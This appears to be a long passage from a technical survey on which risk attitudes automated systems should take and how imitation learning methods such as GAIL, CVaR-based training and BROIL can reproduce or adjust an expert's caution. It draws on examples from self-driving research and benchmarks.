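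A regulator can turn such a bargain into a rule for everyone. A fixed limit is crude, though, because it is the same for an ambulance and a car on a shopping trip. It works better as an outer bound within which the system follows the user's risk attitude. Clatterbuck and colleagues call this "deference with guardrails", one of seven arrangements they list, which range from full deference to the user to a single attitude fixed by the developer.

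### When the user's attitude is unknown

Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that when we choose for someone else, we should use their risk attitude if we know it and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. In her example, which Clatterbuck and colleagues quote, a carpool driver discovers that the back seatbelts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to set off without seatbelts, but not to fix them first and arrive late, even if everyone would have preferred to go without.

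Clatterbuck and colleagues object that missing a gain can be as bad as suffering a loss. A client can reasonably complain if an overcautious adviser deprives them of the chance of a much better retirement. They argue that treating the loss as worse already assumes a strong kind of risk aversion. A defender of Buchak could reply that the rule concerns what we may do without permission, and that a client who wants more risk can ask for it. This reply is persuasive if the user can easily change the system's risk setting, but much less so if the developer has fixed it.

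The rule also depends heavily on what counts as reasonable. If Ben's attitude is the most cautious reasonable one, the system can merge when its crash chance is below about 1 in 5,010. If minimising CVaR over the worst 1% of outcomes is also reasonable, the limit falls to about 1 in 50,100.

Buchak considers her rule part of ordinary morality, so we might expect people to take fewer risks for others than for themselves. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference. Their measure, g, expresses the difference in standard deviations, and a positive value means that people took more risk for others. It was 0.009 overall, but it varied with the type of decision:

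| Type of decision | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | −0.267 | −0.430 to −0.105 |
| Financial | 0.010 | −0.099 to 0.120 |
| Relationships | 0.554 | 0.285 to 0.823 |

If choices follow a normal distribution, the medical figure means the average person choosing for someone else is more cautious than about 61% of people choosing for themselves. Nearly all the financial studies involved small sums, so they are weak evidence of how people would handle someone else's pension.

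Another meta-analysis, Polman and Wu's *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020), also found a small average difference, d = 0.10 on a similar scale. That figure comes from Mayiwar's *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (2025), which also reports effects ranging from −0.66 to −0.78 in studies of high-stakes hypothetical choices. The small average therefore includes much larger differences in the opposite direction.

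Mayiwar then ran four experiments with 1,337 people, including financial advisers and hospital leaders. They chose between a safe and a risky option, either for themselves or for a client or colleague, and did not consistently take more or less risk for others than for themselves. The experiments were large enough to detect effects like those in the high-stakes studies, but could have missed smaller ones.

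An older meta-analysis by Pavel Atanasov, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021), did find that people are more cautious when choosing for others, with an effect size of d = 0.15 overall and 0.33 when losses were possible. Together, the results suggest that people are more cautious for others in some settings, especially medicine, but not in general. A system trained on doctors' decisions for patients may therefore be more cautious than one trained on what the same doctors would choose for themselves.

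### One decision or thousands

Risk neutrality looks more attractive to someone who controls many decisions at once. Thoma argues in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that the right risk attitude for a system depends on whether it acts for an individual, such as its user, or for someone who controls many systems, such as a designer or regulator.

In 1963, the economist Paul Samuelson discussed a bet in which a fair coin decides whether you win 200 or lose 100. You gain 50 on average, but many people refuse to play once. Many of them would accept 100 independent plays, where you gain 5,000 on average and lose money overall only if you win 33 times or fewer, which happens about once in 2,300.

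Thoma's example of an automated rescue centre has the same odds. The centre can save one person for certain, or send its team to another accident with an even chance of saving three people or nobody. The risky option saves either two more people than the safe one or one fewer. A human coordinator who faces this choice once could reasonably choose to save the one person. But a designer whose software will face it 100 times can expect to save 150 people by always taking the risk, and 100 by always playing safe. The chance that the risky policy saves fewer people overall is only about 1 in 2,300.

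Thoma also describes a self-driving car approaching a stumbling pedestrian. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Thoma thinks many people would stay in the lane to rule out two deaths. But over 100,000 such situations, staying would kill 300 people on average and changing lanes would kill 200. Thoma concludes that systems acting for designers or regulators should be risk-neutral in each choice.

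Samuelson argued that refusing one play of a bet but accepting 100 can be inconsistent. If you would refuse the bet no matter how much you had already won or lost, you would refuse the last of the 100 plays, so you should prefer 99 plays to 100. By the same reasoning, you should prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none. Thoma replies that this is not a problem for automated systems. The user and the designer are different people facing different choices, so the user can reasonably refuse one risk while the designer accepts thousands.

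The user can still object that the gain belongs to the group. If 100 people each play the bet once, they will almost certainly gain money as a group, but about half of them will lose 100. A company could share the winnings so that everyone gets about 50, but a rescue service can't share out the lives it saves. Thoma accepts that a risk-averse user would not endorse a risk-neutral design, and that imposing one takes away choices on which reasonable people differ. But deferring to users' caution would cause more deaths overall, so Thoma concludes that either answer involves a sacrifice.

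The lane-change example suggests a reply for the designer. Suppose the three people at risk don't know which of them will be the pedestrian. Each has a 0.1% chance of dying if the car stays in its lane and a 0.067% chance if it changes lanes. All three should want it to change lanes, however cautious they are, because each will either live or die and changing lanes makes death less likely. A car that stays in its lane to avoid a double fatality therefore acts against what all three would want. *Rank-weighted utilitarianism and the veil of ignorance* raises a related objection to Buchak's wider theory of fair distribution, arguing that it can recommend choices that go against everyone's preferences.

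The smaller the risky policy's average advantage, the more decisions it takes to make that policy safe. In a variation of the rescue example, Thoma lowers the chance of saving three people to 34%. The risky option then saves 1.02 people on average, so a risk-neutral centre would still choose it. But over 100 decisions it would save fewer people than the safe option about 46% of the time. It would take about 27,000 decisions to bring that figure down to 1%.

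### When copies fail together

Thoma's calculations assume that outcomes are independent. But copies of one system share software, training data and often sensors, so a single fault can affect them all at once.

Suppose that in 1 of every 100 batches of Samuelson's bet, a shared fault makes every play lose, and that the coins are otherwise fair and independent. The average gain per play falls only from 50 to 48.50, so someone who plays once would hardly notice. But a batch of 100 plays now loses money overall about once in 96 times, and when it does, it nearly always loses the full 10,000. Increasing the batch to 10,000 plays leaves the chance of an overall loss at about 1% and raises the loss to 1 million.

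The designer now has the same reason to be cautious as someone who takes a gamble only once, but with far more at stake. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite sudden crashes in financial markets dominated by high-frequency trading as an example of the harm that fast, numerous and often correlated systems can cause.

A designer could be cautious about faults that all the cars share but risk-neutral about chance events that differ from car to car, such as another driver braking suddenly. Shared faults therefore don't justify making every car more cautious at every merge. Releasing new software to a few cars first, for instance, limits the damage from a shared fault without making each car wait for larger gaps. But designers may not discover which faults are shared until many cars have failed.

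### Recent proposals for AI agents

Repeating a gamble can also change what a user should want. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that if AI agents let people make many more risky choices, even cautious people may have reason to act more like risk-neutral ones. In their example, many people would refuse a single coin flip that wins $1,000 or loses $750, but would be more willing to accept 100 of them. The chance of losing money overall on 100 flips is about 1 in 15, so a very cautious person could still refuse.

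*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) includes tests of risk aversion in AI agents. In some tests the agent allocates a limited computing budget, and in others it acts as a financial adviser and chooses investments for a user. The same degree of caution could suit the adviser and waste the computing budget, so we need a separate target for each role to judge the results against.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes a comparison version of an AI agent that treats its risk attitude as "a setting". It is risk-neutral by default, but its developers or operator can specify a degree of risk aversion, α. It then values an amount of money x at

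u(x) = −exp(−αx)

By default, this agent prefers an even chance of $100 or nothing to a sure $40. But with α set to 0.01, the sure $40 scores −0.670 and the gamble averages −0.684, so the agent takes the sure $40.

With this formula, the agent's choice between two gambles doesn't depend on how much money it already has, so Samuelson's argument applies exactly. With α at 0.01, the agent refuses one play of his bet and also refuses 100 plays together, even though 100 plays almost never lose money overall. No value of α makes it refuse one play and accept 100. An operator who chose α by asking users about single bets could therefore end up with an agent that turns down long series of bets the users would accept.

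## Training a system to a chosen risk attitude

If designers want a system to share the expert's risk attitude, they should train it to reproduce the expert's whole spread of outcomes, not just the average. If they want a different attitude, the system should keep the expert's skill but weigh risks differently.

### How generative adversarial imitation works

Much of the work on reproducing an expert's attitude builds on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016. GAIL trains two neural networks against each other. One is the learner's policy, and the other, the discriminator, tries to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's. Training repeats three steps:

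1. The learner attempts the task many times with its current policy.
2. The discriminator looks at situations and actions from both the learner and the expert. It adjusts D(s, a), its estimate of the probability that action a in situation s came from the learner.
3. The learner treats log D(s, a) as a cost and uses reinforcement learning to lower it. This moves it towards actions that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's.

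The two networks pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

min over π, max over D of ( E( log D(s, a) ) for the learner + E( log(1 − D(s, a)) ) for the expert − H(π) )

H(π) measures how random the policy is, and subtracting it encourages the learner to explore.

If the discriminator cannot distinguish the learner from the expert at all, the learner takes each action in each situation as often as the expert does. Average total cost depends only on these frequencies, so the learner's average equals the expert's under any cost function, but the spread of their total costs can still differ.

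Suppose a delivery trip has two legs, and the first causes a 10-minute delay half the time. On the second leg, the driver can take a main road that always adds 5 minutes, or a shortcut that adds either nothing or 10 minutes with equal probability. A cautious expert driver takes the shortcut when on time and the main road when already late. This expert is 10 minutes late on average and never more than 15.

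A learner that sees only its location, not the clock, observes the expert taking each road half the time. If it picks a road at random with equal odds, it is also 10 minutes late on average. But on 1 trip in 8 it takes the short cut when it is already late, loses another 10 minutes and arrives 20 minutes late.

### Adding the worst outcomes to the objective

Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017), in *RAIL: Risk-Averse Imitation Learning*, looked for this problem in five simulated robot tasks. (Their method is unrelated to the 2026 method of the same name.) They added one term to GAIL's objective:

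λ × CVaR(Z; α)

Z is the total cost that the discriminator assigns to a run, α is 10%, and λ is between 0.25 and 0.75 depending on the task. The algorithm computes the CVaR with the Rockafellar and Uryasev formula and adjusts the cut-off ν during training along with the two networks.

The table gives the CVaR of each policy's true cost over the worst 10% of runs. Lower is better, and most of the figures are negative because the tasks reward progress.

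| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (arm) | 6.3 | 13.3 | 9.4 |
| Hopper (one leg) | −2,675 | −1,348 | −3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | −3,357 | −2,221 | −2,946 |
| Walker (two legs) | −2,311 | −3,359 | −3,940 |
| Humanoid | −4,591 | −1,299 | −4,640 |

GAIL had a worse tail than the expert in four of the five tasks, and RAIL improved on GAIL in all of them. But each policy had only 50 test runs, so each tail figure is an average over about five runs.

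RAIL also had a better tail than the expert in three tasks, so it did not reproduce the expert's attitude. In *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2019) explain that this is because RAIL compares the learner's average and CVaR with the expert's average alone, and so ignores how much risk the expert took. They add that one of the gradients in the RAIL paper appears to be wrong, and that they did not find such bad tails when they ran the same GAIL code.

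Their own method, RS-GAIL, aims for the lowest average cost among policies whose CVaR is no higher than the expert's. Because the learner doesn't know the expert's cost function, the discriminator searches for one that makes the learner look worst by comparison. It scores both of them by

E(Z) + λ × CVaR(Z; α)

Lacotte and colleagues prove that matching an expert's average behaviour closely does not ensure a similar level of risk. If the learner's frequencies of situations and actions are within a distance δ of the expert's, their CVaRs over the worst fraction α of outcomes can still differ by δ/α or more. For the worst 1% of outcomes, the difference can be 100δ or more.

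They tested RS-GAIL on four simulated tasks with added randomness, using 100 expert runs for each. In one task, a cart had to balance a pole while the force on it varied unpredictably. Over the worst 30% of runs, the expert's cost was −294, and RS-GAIL came closest with −208, against −163 for RAIL and −109 for GAIL. In a pendulum swing-up task, the same measure was 401 for the expert and above 1,400 for all three methods. The other two tasks involved walking and used risk-neutral experts, so they couldn't test whether RS-GAIL reproduces caution.

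### Matching the whole return distribution

Matching the average and the CVaR can still miss much of what an expert does. A delivery driver who always takes the main road is 5 or 15 minutes late, with equal probability. This driver has the same average lateness as the expert and the same CVaR for every α up to one half, but is never on time, while the expert is on time on a quarter of trips.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, therefore try to match the expert's entire return distribution. They measure the mismatch by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If this distance is at most ε, the average returns differ by at most ε and the CVaRs at level α by at most ε/α.

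Their policies depend on the current situation, the step and the reward collected so far. In the delivery example, such a policy can take the main road when the delivery is running late. They prove that, for any expert, some policy of this kind has exactly the same return distribution.

Two algorithms, RS-BC and RS-KT, both require the expert's reward function. RS-BC is behaviour cloning that also tracks the reward accumulated so far. For each situation and rounded reward total, it counts how often the expert chose each action and copies those frequencies. RS-KT also requires the environment's transition probabilities. It estimates the expert's return distribution from the total rewards in the recorded demonstrations, then uses a linear programme to find the policy whose return distribution is closest to that estimate.

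In 50 small random problems with five steps each, the average distance from the expert after 10,000 demonstrations was 0.005 for RS-BC, 0.011 for RS-KT and 0.068 for ordinary cloning. With 20 demonstrations the distances were much closer, at 0.081, 0.095 and 0.099 respectively. Ordinary cloning did slightly better than both when the expert ignored the reward so far, because it had less to learn. In problems with 300 situations, RS-BC barely improved with more data, since few demonstrations shared the same situation and reward so far. RS-KT avoids this difficulty in theory, because the number of demonstrations it needs does not depend on the number of situations.

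*What Matters when Modeling Human Behavior using Imitation Learning?* (Muni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about standard methods. People are sensitive to risk and use past experience, so methods that assume otherwise can't represent all the policies that are best for them. The remaining gap is practical, because Lazzati and Metelli have no usable algorithm for an unknown reward function and tested their other algorithms only on small artificial problems.

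Matching outcomes also makes sense only if the learner is about as skilled as the expert. Suppose the car crashes in 1 of every 200 merges and the expert in 1 of every 1,000. The distance between their return distributions is 40.1 if the car always merges and 30.0 if it always waits. Merging at one gap in five, chosen at random, gives the closest match, with a distance of 16.0. The car then crashes as often per gap as the expert, but its expected return is −6.0, whereas always waiting would give a return of 0.

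### Inferring the reward, then choosing a CVaR level

The most direct way to keep the expert's skill but change the risk attitude is to infer the expert's reward function with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), then train the system to optimize conditional value at risk (CVaR) at a chosen level. The system uses its own crash probabilities, so it can account for a difference in skill between itself and the expert.

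The second step is harder than ordinary reinforcement learning because the CVaR of a whole trip isn't the CVaR of the next step plus the CVaR of the rest. One shortcut is to apply CVaR again at every step, but this can make a system far too cautious. With two steps and α at 10%, the system may end up planning for the worst 10% of the worst 10%, or 1% of trips.

The standard solution treats the cut-off ν in the CVaR formula as an allowance. Only costs beyond the allowance count, and the system tracks how much of it remains. The best action then depends only on the current situation and the remaining allowance. In the usual version, however, the system gets no feedback on whether it has exceeded the allowance until the task ends, which makes learning slow.

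In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) penalize the system for each addition to the overspend as soon as it happens. They prove that this does not change which policies are best. Their algorithm learns what to do for every possible allowance at once, so a single training run covers every risk level.

The algorithm was tested on a simulated robot crossing a grid with craters. The penalty was 1 for each step and 10 for entering a crater, and the robot sometimes moved in an unintended direction. As α fell from 1 to 0.01, the robot entered fewer craters. At an α of about 0.5 to 0.6, it switched from the short route to a longer, safer one. The algorithm stores a value for every combination of situation, allowance and action, so it would need a neural network to handle a task like driving.

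Methods that use neural networks often learn only from the worst runs, which wastes most of their data. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) describes a way to learn from all runs and reports much faster learning in tasks where researchers could check that the policy was cautious.

### Counting caution twice

Better optimisation won't give a system the risk attitude we chose if the inferred reward already includes the expert's caution. Ben minimises CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes, so he merges only when his crash chance is below 1 in 5,010. An analyst who knows his crash chances but assumes he is risk-neutral will infer a crash cost of 100,180, about ten times the true 10,000.

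Suppose the designers want the system to be as cautious as Ben, and train it to minimise CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes with the inferred cost. It will merge only when its crash chance is below

0.1 × 20 / (100,180 + 20) = 1 in 50,100

This is ten times stricter than Ben's own limit. The system counts his caution twice, in the penalty for a crash and in the CVaR. If the designers want a risk-neutral system instead, the inflated penalty will make it behave like Ben.

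A bold expert causes the opposite error. For the driver who counts losses at half their size, the same analyst would infer a crash cost of 5,000. A system trained on that cost with CVaR at 10% would merge when the chance of a crash was as high as 1 in 2,510, twice the limit its designers intended.

To avoid this, the analyst has to infer the reward with a model that describes the expert's risk attitude separately, and then replace only the attitude. Lazzati and Metelli designed their utility functions to be transferable in this way, but their method assumes the reward is already known. Singh and colleagues' risk-sensitive IRL infers both the reward and the risk attitude.

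The analyst can check the result by training the system with the inferred reward and the assumed risk attitude. If the system has the expert's skill, it should behave like the expert. This check can expose a bad fit, but it would miss the error with Ben, because a risk-neutral system with a crash cost of 100,180 makes all the same choices as Ben at the merge. To catch that error, the check would have to include choices whose costs the analyst already knows, such as the shortcut over the bridge.

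### Caution about the reward itself

A system can also be cautious because it doesn't know what the expert wants. Bayesian IRL gives a probability to each candidate reward function instead of picking one. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use these probabilities to choose a policy, a method they call BROIL. For costs, their policy minimises

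λ × E(C) + (1 − λ) × CVaR(C; α)

Here C is the policy's expected cost under one candidate cost function, with the expectation taken over events in the world. CVaR then averages C over the candidates under which the policy does worst. With λ = 1 the objective depends only on the average over all candidates, and with λ = 0 only on the average over the worst ones.

Suppose a system crashes in 1 of every 1,000 merges and assigns a 95% probability to a crash cost of 5,000 and 5% to one of 50,000. The expected cost of merging is −14.98 if a crash costs 5,000 and 30.02 if it costs 50,000. The average is −12.73, and the CVaR over the worst 5% is 30.02. The merge scores −8.5 with λ at 0.9, so the system goes ahead, but 8.6 with λ at 0.5, so it waits.

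Suppose the system learns that the penalty for a crash is exactly 10,000. Only one candidate remains, so C is −9.98 for certain, and the system merges at any value of λ. A system with Ben's attitude and the same crash chance would wait. Even at its most cautious, then, BROIL does not protect against bad luck in the world when the reward is known. A designer who wants caution about both uncertain rewards and bad luck has to build in each separately.

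Brown, Niekum and Petrik first tested the method on a factory that can replace ageing machine parts or leave them. They drew 2,000 possible sets of costs, in which leaving old parts was usually cheap but occasionally very expensive. The policy never replaced anything when λ was 1, but when λ was 0 it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Values in between traded a little average performance for much better results under the worst sets of costs.

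BROIL can go wrong if its candidate rewards aren't believable. Standard Bayesian IRL assumes that the expert usually chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. If the expert was Ben, the likely candidates will all penalize crashes too heavily, and BROIL will then add more caution.

Finding the candidates is also slow, because standard Bayesian IRL has to solve the whole task again for each one. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, avoid this by having someone rank the demonstrations. A candidate reward R is likely if it gives higher totals to the better-ranked runs. For a run j that ranks above a run i, the probability is

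exp(β × R(j)) / ( exp(β × R(i)) + exp(β × R(j)) )

where β measures confidence in the rankings. Their method, Bayesian reward extrapolation, produced 100,000 candidates for an Atari game in about five minutes on a laptop. The standard method took more than ten hours to produce one. Policies trained on the average of the candidates beat the best of the 12 demonstrations in all five games tested.

The spread of candidate rewards also exposed a policy that exploited the inferred reward. In the shooting game Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing had a true score of 0, but its predicted average was 102.5, against 57.6 for the best of four trained policies, because it survived so long. At the 5th percentile of the candidates, the do-nothing policy scored −1,557 and the best trained policy scored 31.5.

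Javed and colleagues extended BROIL in 2021 to tasks with continuous movements and unknown dynamics. Researchers are still working on scaling the inference. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents its method as a step towards Bayesian IRL for larger tasks, partly so that systems can use the remaining uncertainty to act robustly.

### Selecting and reweighting demonstrations

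Designers can also change the system's risk attitude by changing its training data. If the recordings come from both bold and cautious drivers, designers can drop the bold drivers' recordings or give them less weight before cloning. This doesn't require a reward function, but someone has to decide which recordings show the wrong attitude.

Designers have to remove from the training data any decisions that were too risky when the expert made them, including those that turned out well. Suppose a driver merges 1,000 times, with a 1 in 300 chance of crashing each time. The driver will crash about three times. If the designers delete only those three recordings, the system will still learn from the 997 successful merges to merge into the same gaps.

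*SafeMIL* (2025) uses examples of unwanted behaviour (non-preferred trajectories) to learn how much weight to give each part of the other recordings, then imitates the reweighted data. In simulated tasks with speed limits or hazards to avoid, it had a lower average cost than the rival methods over the worst 50%, 30%, 20% and 10% of outcomes (CVaR).

Reweighting can't produce an attitude that nobody in the recordings had. If Ben is the most cautious driver in the pool, the system can become at most as cautious as he is. Selecting a small group of drivers also leaves the system less data to learn driving skill from.

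### Limits on an imitated policy

A designer can leave the imitated policy unchanged and add a rule that overrides it. For example, the rule might forbid any merge with a crash chance above 1 in 5,010. A system cloned from a bold driver would then steer like that driver but let more gaps in traffic pass before merging.

The rule can make a bold policy more cautious but not a timid one bolder, because it only removes options. It also depends on an estimate of the crash chance. If that estimate is ten times too low, the system will accept gaps with a crash chance of 1 in 501.

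*Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) instead puts a CVaR safety limit into training, adding a penalty to the imitation loss whenever the policy breaks the limit. The system copies the expert where that is safe, and elsewhere stays as close to the expert as the limit allows. This suits an expert who was safe in the recorded conditions but would not be safe in those the system will face. Because the method uses a penalty rather than a strict rule, the trained policy may still break the limit in some cases where doing so allows closer imitation.

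Many methods limit only the average cost, which allows occasional disasters if most runs have low costs. *BCPPO* (2026) reports 175 training runs using several of these methods and some that control the tail. In 18 of the runs, the final policy met the limit on average cost, but its CVaR exceeded that limit. The average was often an adequate guide, but a designer who wants to limit the tail should measure it directly.

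### Making the risk level an input

All these methods fix the risk attitude during training, except the algorithm that learns for every allowance at once. Different users and situations call for different levels of caution, so a designer may want one system whose caution can change after training.

Language models first learn by imitating human text. Developers often then train a reward model on people's judgements of responses, and train the language model to score well on it. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built such a system by training a language model to maximise the CVaR of this score over the responses it might give to each prompt. The uncertainty comes from the model's random choice of words, not from events in the world.

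During training, the model receives a randomly chosen α along with each prompt. A small network turns α into a mixture of five sets of adjustments to the model's parameters. This adds about 1% to the model's size. The researchers trained it with α at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, then tested it at the values in between. The table shows results for avoiding harmful responses, where higher scores are better.

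| Model | CVaR score, α = 0.2 | CVaR score, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with α stated in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 |
| Trained only for α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Trained only for α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Separately trained for the α tested | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| One model with α as an input | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The single model almost matched the separately trained ones, and stating α in the prompt of an untrained model had little effect. But the model trained only for α = 0.1 did nearly as well at both levels, so caution barely lowered performance in this task and there was little need for an adjustable α. The single model had a larger advantage in a second task, writing positive film reviews. At α = 0.8, it scored 0.90 and the model trained for α = 0.1 scored 0.79, although results varied by about 0.2 between training runs.

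These results come from a very small model with 70 million parameters, but Liu, Wu and colleagues also report tests on models with up to 8 billion. The method needs a reward model that detects rare, serious harm, and the language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Evaluation by a separate AI judge supported the main findings, but the researchers note that human evaluation would still be valuable.

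### When nobody demonstrated the cautious choice

A system with a new risk attitude often needs to take actions that the experts never took. Suppose every recorded driver merged at every gap. The data then show how merges turn out, but not what happens to a car that waits at the end of a slip road. The system can have the right reward function and the right α and still be unable to predict whether waiting is safe.

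Suppose the system assigns waiting a loss of 0, as in the merging example, but here the car behind runs into 1 in every 500 waiting cars, and each collision has a loss of 10,000. If the system crashes in 1 of every 1,000 merges and minimises CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes, it scores merging at 80.2 and waiting at 0, so it waits. The true score for waiting is 0.002 × 10,000 / 0.1 = 200, so a system meant to be careful has chosen the more dangerous option.

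Methods that learn only from recordings often deal with this by staying close to the recorded actions. *RAMAC* (2025) does so by adding a behaviour cloning loss while training a policy to maximise CVaR. If that loss has a large weight, the system will merge as the people in the recordings did, even with a very small α, but with a small weight it may wait based on a guess.

Caution about the reward can also make a system favour whatever the experts did. Brown, Niekum and Petrik gave BROIL a single demonstration on a grid with white and red squares. The demonstrator used only white squares, so the penalty for red was unknown. With λ = 1, the system took a shortcut through red. A cautious version, which measured its performance against the demonstrator's, avoided red completely. That was sensible on the grid, but at the merge the unfamiliar choice is to wait, so the same reasoning could make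 a system copy bold drivers more closely.

A good policy may also look dangerous if it does things the demonstrations never showed. In the game Breakout, Brown, Coleman and colleagues used demonstrations that scored up to 32 to train a policy that scored 401. At the 5th percentile of the candidate rewards, this policy's predicted result was −370, far below the 1.0 predicted for a policy that never released the ball. None of the demonstrations had reached the upper layers of bricks, so the candidate rewards differed on whether hitting those bricks was good.

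The researchers then added one run of the good policy, ranked above the original demonstrations, and one run of the idle policy, ranked below them. The 5th percentile rose to 289 for the good policy and fell to −13.5 for the idle one.

Two well-chosen runs were enough in Breakout because only the reward was uncertain. To learn what happens when a car waits, a driving system needs examples of cars that waited. Designers could ask some of the experts to let safe gaps go by, or have the system practise waiting in a simulator. The simulator would have to model the drivers behind realistically, because they are the main danger to a waiting car.

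## Evidence from driving

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) reports a simulator study of whether people want an automated car to drive as they do. Each of 15 students first drove a 9.6-mile route that included merging, overtaking slow cars and turning at traffic lights. In a later session, the student rode as a passenger while the simulated car repeated some of these tasks in four styles: the student's own recorded driving, another student's, and an aggressive and a defensive style that the researchers had recorded themselves.

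The students did not know that any of the styles was theirs. To disguise their driving, the researchers changed the scenery, smoothed out wobbles in the steering and reordered the tasks. They then scored every drive for defensiveness, using features such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed through a junction. The students' favourite styles scored as more defensive than their own driving (p = 0.012, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 1 time in 80).

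Most students nevertheless thought they were choosing their own style. On each task, between 80% and 93% gave their top rating to the style they believed was closest to theirs. The style they preferred correlated at 0.86 with the style they thought was theirs. But on each task 46–67% of the students failed to identify their real style, and the style they thought was theirs correlated at only 0.40 with their real one. A designer might therefore learn more about people's preferences by asking them to point out "their" style than by recording how they drive.

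The evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests, because the test treated about 60 choices as independent although only 15 people made them. The difference was also significant in only two of the four tasks: overtaking a slow car in busy traffic and turning left at traffic lights. In another task, the students' favourite styles were on average slightly more aggressive than their own driving, and one student complained that their own recorded car left too much room. Passengers may also prefer gentle driving for comfort, since they can't anticipate the next braking, rather than to avoid crashes.

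In *MAVERIC*, Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023) found more disagreement about whether a car should drive more cautiously or more aggressively than its owner. They recorded 30 people driving a simulator that moves like a real car, and trained a neural network to describe each person's driving style with three numbers. Changing these numbers in one direction makes the driving more aggressive. Another 24 people then drove the simulator and rode in it while it drove in several versions of their own style, including a close copy, a more aggressive version and a more cautious one. More than a quarter preferred the cautious version, and more than a fifth preferred the aggressive one.

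People who described themselves as fast drivers tended to rate the aggressive version more highly. This contradicts an earlier study, cited by Schrum and colleagues, in which aggressive drivers liked defensive driving even more than other people did. More conscientious people tended to favour the cautious version. With 24 people and many possible correlations, some of these patterns may be due to chance. But preferences varied, which is a reason not to make every car more cautious than its owner by the same amount, even before considering the people outside the car.

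### What the recordings contain

The same experiment shows how a system can inherit speeding. The researchers told participants to drive as they normally would where the limit is 55 mph. Average speeds ranged from 54.5 mph at the cautious end of the scale to 78.6 mph at the aggressive end. The copies matched their drivers' speeds with 93.6% accuracy, so a copy of one of the fastest drivers would also have driven far above the limit. People may drive faster in a simulator, where they can't get hurt or fined, than on a real road.

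Drivers' speed did not predict how closely they followed the car ahead. Their minimum following distance had no significant correlation with their aggressiveness, perhaps because they could always change lanes to overtake. A system with a single setting for caution could therefore get either speed or following distance wrong.

Many research planners, the programs that decide where a self-driving car should go, learn from recordings of real driving. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos et al., 2024) describes nuPlan, one of the largest collections, which holds 1,282 hours of driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. The drivers were vehicle operators instructed to drive naturally and safely, so they may have been more careful than the general public. The researchers left out driving at night and in heavy rain because it would have made their automatic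 labels less accurate. A planner trained on nuPlan therefore has no examples of how much these drivers slow down in those conditions.

The recordings are also weak evidence of how skilled the drivers were. *TerraTransfer++* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates from US crash rates that a collision happens about once in 16,000 hours of driving. At that rate, 1,282 hours would have only about a 1-in-13 chance of containing even one. An analyst therefore could not separate skilled drivers from bold ones, like Ana and Ben, by counting their crashes in nuPlan.

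A planner's speeding isn't good evidence of imitation unless we also know how much planners speed without imitation. In *TreeIRL*, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared seven planners in 7,051 simulated scenes based on human driving in Las Vegas and scored each planner's speeding from 0 (none) to 1 (serious violations).

| Planner | How it decides | Speeding | Collisions per scene | Distance relative to the human |
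|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Fixed rule for following the car ahead | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| DriveIRL | Most human-like of a standard set of options | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| DriveIRL-Safe | The same, after removing options that look unsafe | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| PBP | Imitation of human drivers | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| TreeIRL | Search for good options, then the most human-like | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.92 |
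| MCTS | Search for the best option under hand-written rewards | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Gigaflow | Practice against copies of itself | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.89 |

PBP, the imitation planner, scored twice as high for speeding as the fixed rule, but MCTS and Gigaflow, which did not learn to drive from people, scored higher still. The reward function for MCTS penalises driving slightly above the limit as much as driving slightly below it, so some speeding is expected. The comparison has no score for the human drivers, so it doesn't show whether PBP speeds as much as the people it learned from.

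### How benchmarks reward caution

A benchmark that combines safety and speed into one score also implies a risk attitude. In nuPlan's simulations, a planner scores zero for a scene if it causes a collision with a vehicle or a person, leaves the road or makes almost no progress. Otherwise, its score is usually

(5T + 5P + 4V + 2C) / 16

T is 1 if the car always keeps enough time to avoid a collision and 0 otherwise. P is the distance covered as a share of the human driver's, V measures how well the car keeps to the speed limit, and C is 1 for a comfortable ride.

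A planner that covers half the human's distance but is otherwise perfect scores 13.5/16 = 0.84. A planner that keeps up with the human but once gets too close to another car scores 11/16 = 0.69. Karnchanachari and colleagues write that their "metrics reward conservative driving", and that a planner that only avoids collisions and stays on the road may beat one that tries to drive like a person.

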